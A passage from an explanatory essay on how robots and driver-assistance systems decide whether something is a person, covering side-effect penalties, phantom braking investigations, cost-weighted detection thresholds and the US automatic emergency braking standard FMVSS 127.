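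One reply is that nobody has more reason to think the box wants to stay than to think it wants to move. If the robot gives each desire a probability of one half, the two cancel out under some versions of the reward but not others. One version counts only losses, because it is meant to prevent harm without requiring help. It caps each value at its starting level, so a box that wanted to move gains nothing when someone moves it, and nothing offsets the loss to a box that wanted to stay.

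| How the robot counts the box | Score for leaving it | Score for moving it | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 3 | Moves it |
| It wants to stay | 20 | 3 | Leaves it |
| It is equally likely to want either, gains and losses count | 10 | 13 | Moves it |
| It is equally likely to want either, only losses count | 10 | 3 | Leaves it |

A penalty that counts only losses therefore favours leaving things as they are, even when the robot doesn't know what goals to attribute to the box. In one of the paper's simulations, several agents take turns playing with a doll, and the first agent decides where to leave it. The first agent moved the doll closer to most of the others when its reward included their average prospects, but left it in place when only losses counted, because moving it would have made one of them worse off. This caution is reasonable if that agent is a person,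 but if it were a mannequin, most of the others would have to walk further without anyone benefiting.

Small doubts can also add up. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that each box has no preferences. The remaining 1% adds an expected penalty of 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 units for each box it moves, which is too little to stop it from moving one. If 16 boxes block the storage unit, the expected penalty for moving them all is 3.2 units, which exceeds the value of the delivery, so the robot gives up.

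### Including rivers on purpose

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues would not consider every such entry a mistake, because they deliberately include "passive or reactive processes such as climate or waterways" among the others. A waterway doesn't choose anything, and its empowerment would be zero.

A good argument for including the waterway is that people and animals downstream depend on its water, and the machine may not have detected any of them. A value function that falls when the waterway dries up would protect them all without needing a list of them. The version of the reward that uses a probability distribution lets a designer include such a function without claiming that the waterway wants anything.

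This answers part of the objection about the box. Including the box is absurd because nobody loses anything when the robot moves it, whereas drying up a stream harms someone. Whether something is an agent is therefore a separate question from whether a machine should avoid disturbing it. A designer who treats the questions separately could include the stream without including the box.

The designer has to write the waterway's value function, but nothing in the waterway's behaviour shows what it should be, since water flows downhill whether or not it floods a house. If the function is based on the needs of the people downstream, the machine may count their loss twice when it has also registered them. Basing it on the water's usual course may make the machine refuse to clear a blocked drain, because that would change the flow. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different agents'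 rewards can have very different scales and that suitable weights may be hard to find. Finding a weight is harder still for a stream, which has no preferences to check the weight against. The paper's main experiments concern agents with tasks to complete, so they don't test how the method handles a waterway.

### A face on the side of a bus

In November 2018, a traffic camera with facial recognition in the Chinese city of Ningbo mistook a face in an advertisement on the side of a bus for a pedestrian. The face was that of Dong Mingzhu, who chairs the appliance maker Gree Electric, and the system recorded her as crossing against a red light. The police admitted the mistake on the social network Weibo and said they had upgraded the system, as Tang (2018) reported for Caixin Global.

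The system found a face and matched it to the right name, but it treated a picture of Dong as Dong herself and attributed the bus's movement to her. Li reported in the South China Morning Post that the bus was moving at the time. A test for purposeful movement might therefore have failed too, because a bus on its route is heading somewhere. Like a baby in a pram, the picture was being carried by something else. Checking for a body below the face, or for depth, would probably have worked better.

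The harm also differed from that in the earlier examples. The false alarm accused a real person of something she hadn't done, rather than blocking a corridor or wasting anyone's time at the junction. Shen's *Facial recognition camera catches top businesswoman "jaywalking"* reports that the city used a large street screen for "naming and shaming" jaywalkers, and Dong's picture appeared on it. She was an unusual kind of bystander, because the system affected her even though she wasn't there.

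### Cars that brake for nothing

There is much more evidence about cars that brake for no visible reason. Uber had its software wait a second before responding to an emergency because it feared such braking. The US regulator has investigated several manufacturers over the problem, and the table shows what the regulator and others have reported.

| Cars | Reports | Crashes | Incidents with injuries | Outcome |
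|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2021–2022 | 25,900 | 0 | 0 | Closed in June 2026 without action |
| Honda CR-V, 2017–2022, and Accord, 2018–2022 | 2,876 | 47 | 93 | Upgraded to an engineering analysis in April 2024 |
| Honda Insight and Passport, 2019–2022 | 475 | 3 | 3 | Upgraded to an engineering analysis |
| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz, 2025–2026 | 376 | 4 | 4 injuries | Recalled in May 2026 |

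The Tesla investigation covered 695,000 cars whose drivers were using Tesla's cruise control or a more advanced driving system. NHTSA (2026) describes a typical complaint as a sudden loss of 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in the lane. Many drivers reported sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. Part of Tesla's data was consistent with the company's mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla released software updates in early 2022, and incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case because it saw little danger to drivers, but said that closing it was not a finding that no defect exists.

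The Honda complaints concern automatic emergency braking, a separate system from the one in the Tesla case. Carrier Management (2024) reported that the CR-V and Accord investigation covers about 3 million vehicles, and it put the number of consumer complaints at 2,876. That seems to be the total from all sources, since NHTSA counted 1,294 complaints made directly to it. About twice as many incidents involved injuries as crashes, which suggests that the braking itself hurt people inside the cars. Honda told the agency that some customers may not have understood the system and its limits. Many complainants said that dealers could not reproduce the problem or told them it was normal.

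In the Insight and Passport case, NHTSA says drivers reported braking with "no apparent obstruction" in the vehicle's path. The cause is clearest in the Hyundai case. The company recalled 421,078 vehicles because software in their front cameras could make them brake too early and unexpectedly, according to NHTSA (2026). Consumer Reports (2026) reported that in all four crashes another vehicle hit the Hyundai from behind. The remedy is a software update.

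About 0.6% to 1.6% of the reports for the Hondas and Hyundais involved a crash, compared with none for the Teslas. One likely reason is that emergency braking slows a car more sharply and gives a following driver less time to react. The comparison is rough, because people are more likely to report a crash than a brief slowdown, and the manufacturers may collect reports in different ways.

None of these documents states that a car mistook something for a person. They record that the drivers saw an empty lane, but not how the software classified whatever it braked for. Shadows on a sunny road suggest that the software detected a solid obstacle where there was none. The cases are therefore good evidence that false alarms can injure people, but they don't show how often cars detect people who aren't there.

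Mistaking noise for an agent and mistaking an object for one need different remedies. A second type of sensor can expose many false obstacles, such as shadows, which reflect no laser pulses of their own. It won't expose a mannequin, because a mannequin is solid. Mistaking a mannequin for a person is fairly minor when it is in the car's lane, since the car should avoid it anyway. The mistake is more serious when the mannequin is standing on the pavement and the car waits for it to cross.

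## How sure a system should be before it treats something as a person

A system should often treat a thing as a person even when it probably isn't one, because failing to recognize a person can be much worse than mistaking an object for one. A delivery robot loses a few seconds if it makes way for a mannequin, but a car that mistakes a person for a mannequin may kill her. How low the probability can be depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

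### The threshold rule

Let p be the probability that the thing is a person, C_F the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss. Each cost is the extra loss from the mistake, compared with acting correctly. Treating the thing as a person is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and treating it as an object is a mistake with probability p. The system should therefore treat it as a person when

(1 − p) · C_F < p · C_M,

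which rearranges to

p > C_F ÷ (C_F + C_M).

If missing a person is as bad as mistaking something else for a person, the probability threshold is 50%. If missing a person is 1,000 times worse, the threshold is 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%.

In the laundry-room example, the robot loses 3 units if it goes back to its bay for nothing. If it blocks the doorway while the resident is inside, she loses 50 units and the robot saves 3, so a miss is a net loss of 47. The threshold is 3 ÷ (3 + 47) = 6%, matching the 0.06 from the weighted sum.

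Many detectors report a person whenever their confidence passes a fixed cut-off. In *The Precautionary Principle as a Heuristic Patch*, Kaivanto and Kwon (2015) argue that the usual 5% significance level in science is a poor guide for policy because it stays the same however harmful false positives and false negatives are. A 50% cut-off has the same fault in a car, where missing a person and reporting one who isn't there are hardly ever equally bad.

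The rule depends on accurate inputs. *When Should the Fire Alarm Go Off*, which models alarm thresholds, points out that even someone who reasons perfectly will choose a bad threshold if she is wrong about how much worse a missed fire is than a false alarm, the background probability of a fire, or how much smoke a fire produces. Nobody knows whether hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 or 100,000 times worse than braking for nothing, and those two estimates give thresholds that differ a hundredfold.

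### Smoke detectors and rustling grass

People put up with a smoke detector that reacts to burnt toast because they want one that never sleeps through a fire. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse applied this reasoning to the body's defences, such as vomiting and panic, and called it the smoke detector principle. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he gives the condition for a defence to be worth its cost:

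cost of the defence < expected harm without it − expected harm with it.

For the doorway, this means 3 < 50p, which again gives a threshold of 6%. Nesse's version also covers defences that only partly work. If braking prevents half the harm, the probability has to be twice as high before braking is worthwhile.

Nesse concludes that if a defence has only minor drawbacks and protects against a large, unpredictable harm, it will produce many false alarms even when it works optimally. Blocking those responses can relieve a lot of suffering, but it is worthwhile only if someone can tell when the response is needed. Uber's one-second delay blocked braking without a reliable way to tell when braking was needed.

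The psychologists Martie Haselton and Daniel Nettle (2006) extended the idea to human judgement in *The Paranoid Optimist*. According to their error management theory, if one kind of mistake was consistently more harmful during human evolution, natural selection favoured a bias towards the other kind. On this account, people over-detect agents because mistaking a rustle in the grass for an enemy wastes only a moment, while mistaking an enemy for the wind can be fatal.

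Ryan McKay and Charles Efferson (2010) object in *The subtleties of error management* that the greater harm of one error justifies cautious actions rather than false beliefs. Someone who hears a noise in the grass can run while correctly believing that it was probably the wind. Similarly, a robot that puts a 2% probability on a mannequin being a person can give way to it without adding it to its list of residents, where the false entry would also distort other decisions.

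The theory is also hard to test, because nobody can measure how much mistakes harmed people's distant ancestors. A researcher who finds a bias in either direction can propose harms that would explain it.

The simple rule also treats each decision as if it were the only one. An animal that flees at every faint sign of a predator may starve, and where predators are always around, it can do better by reacting less often. Similarly, a delivery robot in a busy corridor would never deliver anything if it stopped for every slight chance of a person.

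### A hundred false alarms for each real one

Suppose that one second of driving in 100,000 holds a real conflict with a pedestrian. A detector catches 99% of these conflicts and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the other seconds. Over 100,000 seconds, that gives

real conflicts caught: 1 × 0.99 ≈ 1

false alarms: 99,999 × 0.001 ≈ 100.

The detector scores very well on both measures, but only about 1% of its alarms are real, because almost all of the seconds it checks have no person in them.

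If a miss is 1,000 times worse than a false alarm, the car should still brake every time, since a 1% chance of a real conflict is ten times the threshold. The hundred false alarms would do 100 units of harm in total, while missing the one real conflict would do 1,000. But the false alarms would all come within 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, so the car would brake unnecessarily about every 17 minutes, which few drivers would accept.

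The likely mistake is to underestimate the harm of a false alarm. Besides the jolt, a following car may hit the braking one from behind, as happened in all four crashes that led to the Hyundai recall. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, raised this risk when it petitioned against the US braking standard. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), which replies to such petitions, describes the Alliance's simulation of a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstruction. The car had to respond within 0.35 seconds, which the Alliance considers faster than a human driver behind it could react.

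False alarms can also lead drivers to switch the system off. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that each false alarm carries a 1% chance of this, and that the system would otherwise have prevented ten more collisions worth 1,000 units each. The false alarm then costs 1 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 101 units, and the threshold rises to

101 ÷ (101 + 1,000) ≈ 9%.

An alarm with a 1% chance of being real no longer justifies hard braking, because with these figures the small risk of losing the system matters a hundred times more than the jolt.

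The harm from a false alarm also varies with traffic. Braking for nothing does almost no harm on an empty road, but it is dangerous with a lorry close behind. A car that monitors the traffic behind it could use a lower threshold for treating something as a person when nothing is close behind.

### Ways to act under doubt

Adjusting the threshold so that a system misses fewer people makes it mistake more other things for people. According to notes on an MIT website, reducing both errors at once usually requires a better proxy, which is a measurable stand-in for what one wants to detect. Designers can also change what the system does while it is unsure.

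A system can keep the probability instead of replacing it with a single label. Suppose a faint noise leads the robot to estimate a 10% chance that somebody is in the laundry room. If its software labels everything below 50% as "empty", the robot will block the doorway. Software that keeps the 10% can compare the expected loss from each option, including finding out more first. The table assumes that looking inside adds a loss of half a unit and reveals for certain whether somebody is there.

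| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Block the doorway | 0.1 × 50 = 5 |
| Go back to the bay | 3 |
| Look inside, then decide | 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 |

Checking whether someone is there is by far the best choice, but once software has classified a space as empty, nothing triggers that check. A stored probability can also be used for several decisions with different thresholds. For example, a 2% chance of a pedestrian may justify easing off the accelerator but not an emergency stop.

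The drawback is that the probability has to be accurate, and a neural network's confidence score is not automatically a probability. Low probabilities are especially hard to check. Among 10,000 things that the software gives a 0.1% chance of being a person, engineers should expect only about ten people, and would have to examine all 10,000 to count them.

A second approach is to avoid anything solid, whatever its class, as Ladkin and Driscoll recommended after the Tempe crash. This protects people whom no classifier recognises, including someone lying in the road or hidden behind a large carton. But "solid" is itself a classification that software can get wrong, and some solid things, such as a steel plate over a roadworks trench, are safe to drive over. The rule works best for things already in the car's path, because predicting what will enter the path is easier when objects are labelled.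 It doesn't help in the laundry room, where the robot blocks the doorway without touching anyone.

Software can make up for some classification failures by treating unknown moving things as vulnerable road users. Cruise's software did so after a collision. A system with this rule would use a thing's measured speed even if it could not classify it, whereas Uber's software assumed that unknown objects would stay put. It is difficult to decide how much room to leave. Somebody running at 3 metres per second covers 6 metres in two seconds, which is more than the width of a lane. A car that kept clear of every place an unknown thing could reach would hardly get down a busy street. The rule also doesn't cover people who are standing still.

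Independent backup systems can reduce either kind of error, depending on how the designer combines them. Take two detectors like the one above, each of which catches 99% of conflicts and raises false alarms in 0.1% of empty seconds. If their errors are independent, the results over 100,000 seconds are:

| When the car brakes | Conflicts caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone raises an alarm | 99% | 100 |
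| Either of two raises an alarm | 99.99% | 200 |
| Both raise an alarm | 98% | 0.1 |

Requiring two detectors to agree doubles the misses from 1% to 2% but removes 99.9% of the false alarms, provided the detectors fail independently. If a tenth of the scenes that fool one detector also fool the other, the car is back to 10 false alarms for each real conflict. Two cameras facing the same low sun will often fail together, so a camera and a radar make a better pair. Backup systems can also interfere with each other, which was one of Uber's reasons for switching off Volvo's system.

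Slowing down is the simplest approach, and it makes the other four work better because it gives the sensors more time. The braking can be gentle. NHTSA considers it unlikely that braking below 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) could cause a crash. Two seconds of braking at just under that rate takes a car from 45 mph to about 34 mph and cuts its stopping distance at 7 m/s² from 29 metres to about 17. The car can then wait for better evidence before braking hard. Gentle braking has so little downside that it is worthwhile at a much lower probability of a person being there than hard braking is.

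A car that slows whenever it is unsure whether something is a person will drive slowly nearly everywhere in a city, and impatient drivers behind it may overtake dangerously. In fog, the car may also fail to slow for a person because it detects no sign that anything is there.

Of the five, keeping the probability and slowing down seem the most useful together, because the car can use the probability to decide when to slow down. It should still avoid anything solid, in case the probabilities are wrong.

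### How regulators set the balance

In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127) will require automatic emergency braking for both vehicles and pedestrians on new cars and light trucks. NHTSA published the final rule in May 2024, under the same title as its later reply to petitions, and estimated that it would save at least 362 lives a year. The current text, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, sets out these pedestrian tests:

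| Test dummy | Car's speed (km/h) | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing from the right at 5 km/h | 10–60 | Day and dark |
| Adult crossing from the left at 8 km/h | 10–60 | Day |
| Child coming out from behind two parked cars at 5 km/h | 10–50 | Day |
| Adult standing in the lane, facing away | 10–55 | Day and dark |
| Adult walking along the lane, away from the car, at 5 km/h | 10–65 | Day and dark |

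In the dark tests, ambient light at road level is at most 0.2 lux, a hundredth of what US guidance recommends for crosswalks. The car has to pass with its low beams and again with its high beams.

The car must not touch the dummy, and it gets no second attempt. Carmakers asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, partly to limit false alarms. NHTSA refused, calculating that allowing contact would lead to 2,192 more minor injuries, 31 more moderate ones, 3 more serious ones and 1 more death each year.

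Two other tests check for false alarms. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel trench plate. In the other, it drives at the same speed between two stationary cars, one on each side of its lane. In both tests, the software must add less than 0.25 g of braking to the driver's own. Consumer Reports wanted no false braking, but NHTSA replied that very light braking is hard to distinguish from wind and tyre friction.

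These tests reveal little about how often a car brakes unnecessarily. The two scenarios are each run with and without manual braking, for a total of four runs of about five seconds each. A detector that raised false alarms at random in 0.1% of seconds would have a 98% chance (0.999²⁰) of passing all four, yet on the road it would brake every 17 minutes on average. Neither scenario includes anything shaped like a person, such as a mannequin on the pavement. NHTSA accepts that the tests are only a baseline and relies on investigations and recalls to catch the problems they miss.

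The standard also bars carmakers from fitting an off switch except in police vehicles, though they may let the system deactivate in certain modes, such as towing. Most drivers therefore can't switch the system off because of false alarms, which removes that risk from the calculation above, but they still have to put up with the alarms.

Carmakers argued that the no-contact rule would cause more false braking. NHTSA called this speculative and assumed in its cost estimates that false alarms would stay as common as they are now. It estimated the benefits at 17 to 21 times the costs, so extra false braking would have to cancel about 94% of the benefits before the rule did more harm than good. That is a strong argument for the rule, but the assumption about false alarms is weak, because a carmaker that can't improve its detector can reduce misses only by lowering the threshold, which causes more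 false alarms. NHTSA is relying on better detectors, and suggests redundant sensors and software that keeps updating its estimate as the car approaches.

The main dispute now is how soon those will arrive. IIHS told NHTSA that 17% of the 2023 systems it had rated by day avoided the dummy in every condition, as did 11% of those it had rated at night. In NHTSA's own tests of six 2023 models, at least one met all the pedestrian requirements.

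On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. The agency's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that 2025 models had difficulty at high speed and in low light in early tests. NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking, a risk it had called speculative two years earlier. Despite the title, the extension is a proposal open for comment, and the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts a final rule. A court challenge to the standard has been on hold since February 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

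Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary, noting that 90% of new cars have some form of automatic braking. A week later, IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reported that 20 manufacturers had fulfilled a voluntary pledge to fit it to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. These figures don't show that the cars could pass the new tests. The pledge covered low-speed braking for other vehicles, not braking for pedestrians on dark roads.

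The international counterpart is UN Regulation No. 152, which applies in the European Union and elsewhere. NHTSA compared the two while writing its rule. The UN regulation allows a car to repeat some failed runs and includes false-alarm tests on curves and in turns. NHTSA agreed that those situations are realistic but kept its own two tests. The US standard is therefore stricter about misses but covers fewer kinds of false alarm.

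Repeat runs can make a test much easier to pass if some failures are allowed. NHTSA's consumer ratings used to pass a car that succeeded in at least five of seven runs. A car that avoids the dummy 90% of the time would pass that test 97% of the time, but would complete all seven runs without a failure only 48% of the time. NHTSA argues that repeat runs suit a new technology but not a mature one tested in ideal conditions. This is reasonable for pedestrian tests, since a car that hits one dummy in ten on a dry, straight track will probably do worse on a real street.

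### One threshold for people with different miss rates

Using the same threshold for everyone can leave some people much less protected than others, even though it sounds fair. Suppose a detector gives each thing a score, and the scores follow normal curves centered on 0 for objects, 3 for children and 4 for adults, each with a standard deviation of 1. *When Should the Fire Alarm Go Off* uses similar curves in its example. The numbers here are invented, but the miss rates in the first row of the table are close to those Li and colleagues measured for Faster R-CNN.

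| Score needed to count as a person | Adults missed | Children missed | Objects taken for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 5% | 27% | 0.8% |
| 1.4 | 0.5% | 5% | 8% |
| 1.4 for small things, 2.4 for tall ones | 5% | 5% | 2.3%, if a fifth of objects are small |

Lowering the cut-off for everything gives children the protection adults already had, but produces ten times as many false alarms. Lowering it only for small things gives children the same protection with about three times as many. The software only needs to measure height to do this, not recognise a child, which it couldn't do before deciding that it had found a person. The lower cut-off may also help some wheelchair users and people who have fallen.

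Adults lose no protection when the car brakes more readily for small things, though someone might object that separate cut-offs treat people unequally. This differs from a competition for jobs or university places, where a lower bar for one group can deprive someone else of a place. The burden of the extra braking falls on the people inside the car and behind it, who have seat belts and crumple zones.

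Using probabilities instead of scores would not remove the problem. If few small things on the road are children, an accurate system will assign a low probability that a small, blurred shape is a child, and will ignore it more often than an equally blurred tall one. The threshold rule minimizes the total harm from errors, regardless of who is harmed. People in rare groups therefore tend to get less protection, as residents with unusual needs did under the option-preservation penalty.

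No threshold can separate a person from an object with the same score. If a detector has never learned to recognise a person in a wheelchair, or receives no signal from someone under a blanket, a threshold low enough to include that person would include everything else too. Protecting people in these cases requires improving the detector or driving more slowly.

Regulators could instead require cars to pass a separate test for each kind of person. A bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Magnus White and Safe Streets for Everyone Act of 2026*, would partly do this. It would require automatic braking to respond to cyclists, wheelchair users and other vulnerable road users across "the entire range of colors and complexions" of skin, clothing and protective gear. It would also write the 2029 deadline into law.

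The bill's part about clothing addresses a failure that IIHS and AAA both found in tests of reflective material. The part about skin is a reasonable precaution, although the best evidence shows no average gap in detection. The bill doesn't mention age or height, even though the gap for children is the best documented. FMVSS 127 uses a child dummy only in daylight, so a car could pass every test without ever braking for a child in the dark. Adding a test with a child dummy in the dark would limit how often cars miss children, and a carmaker could not pass it by missing more adults.
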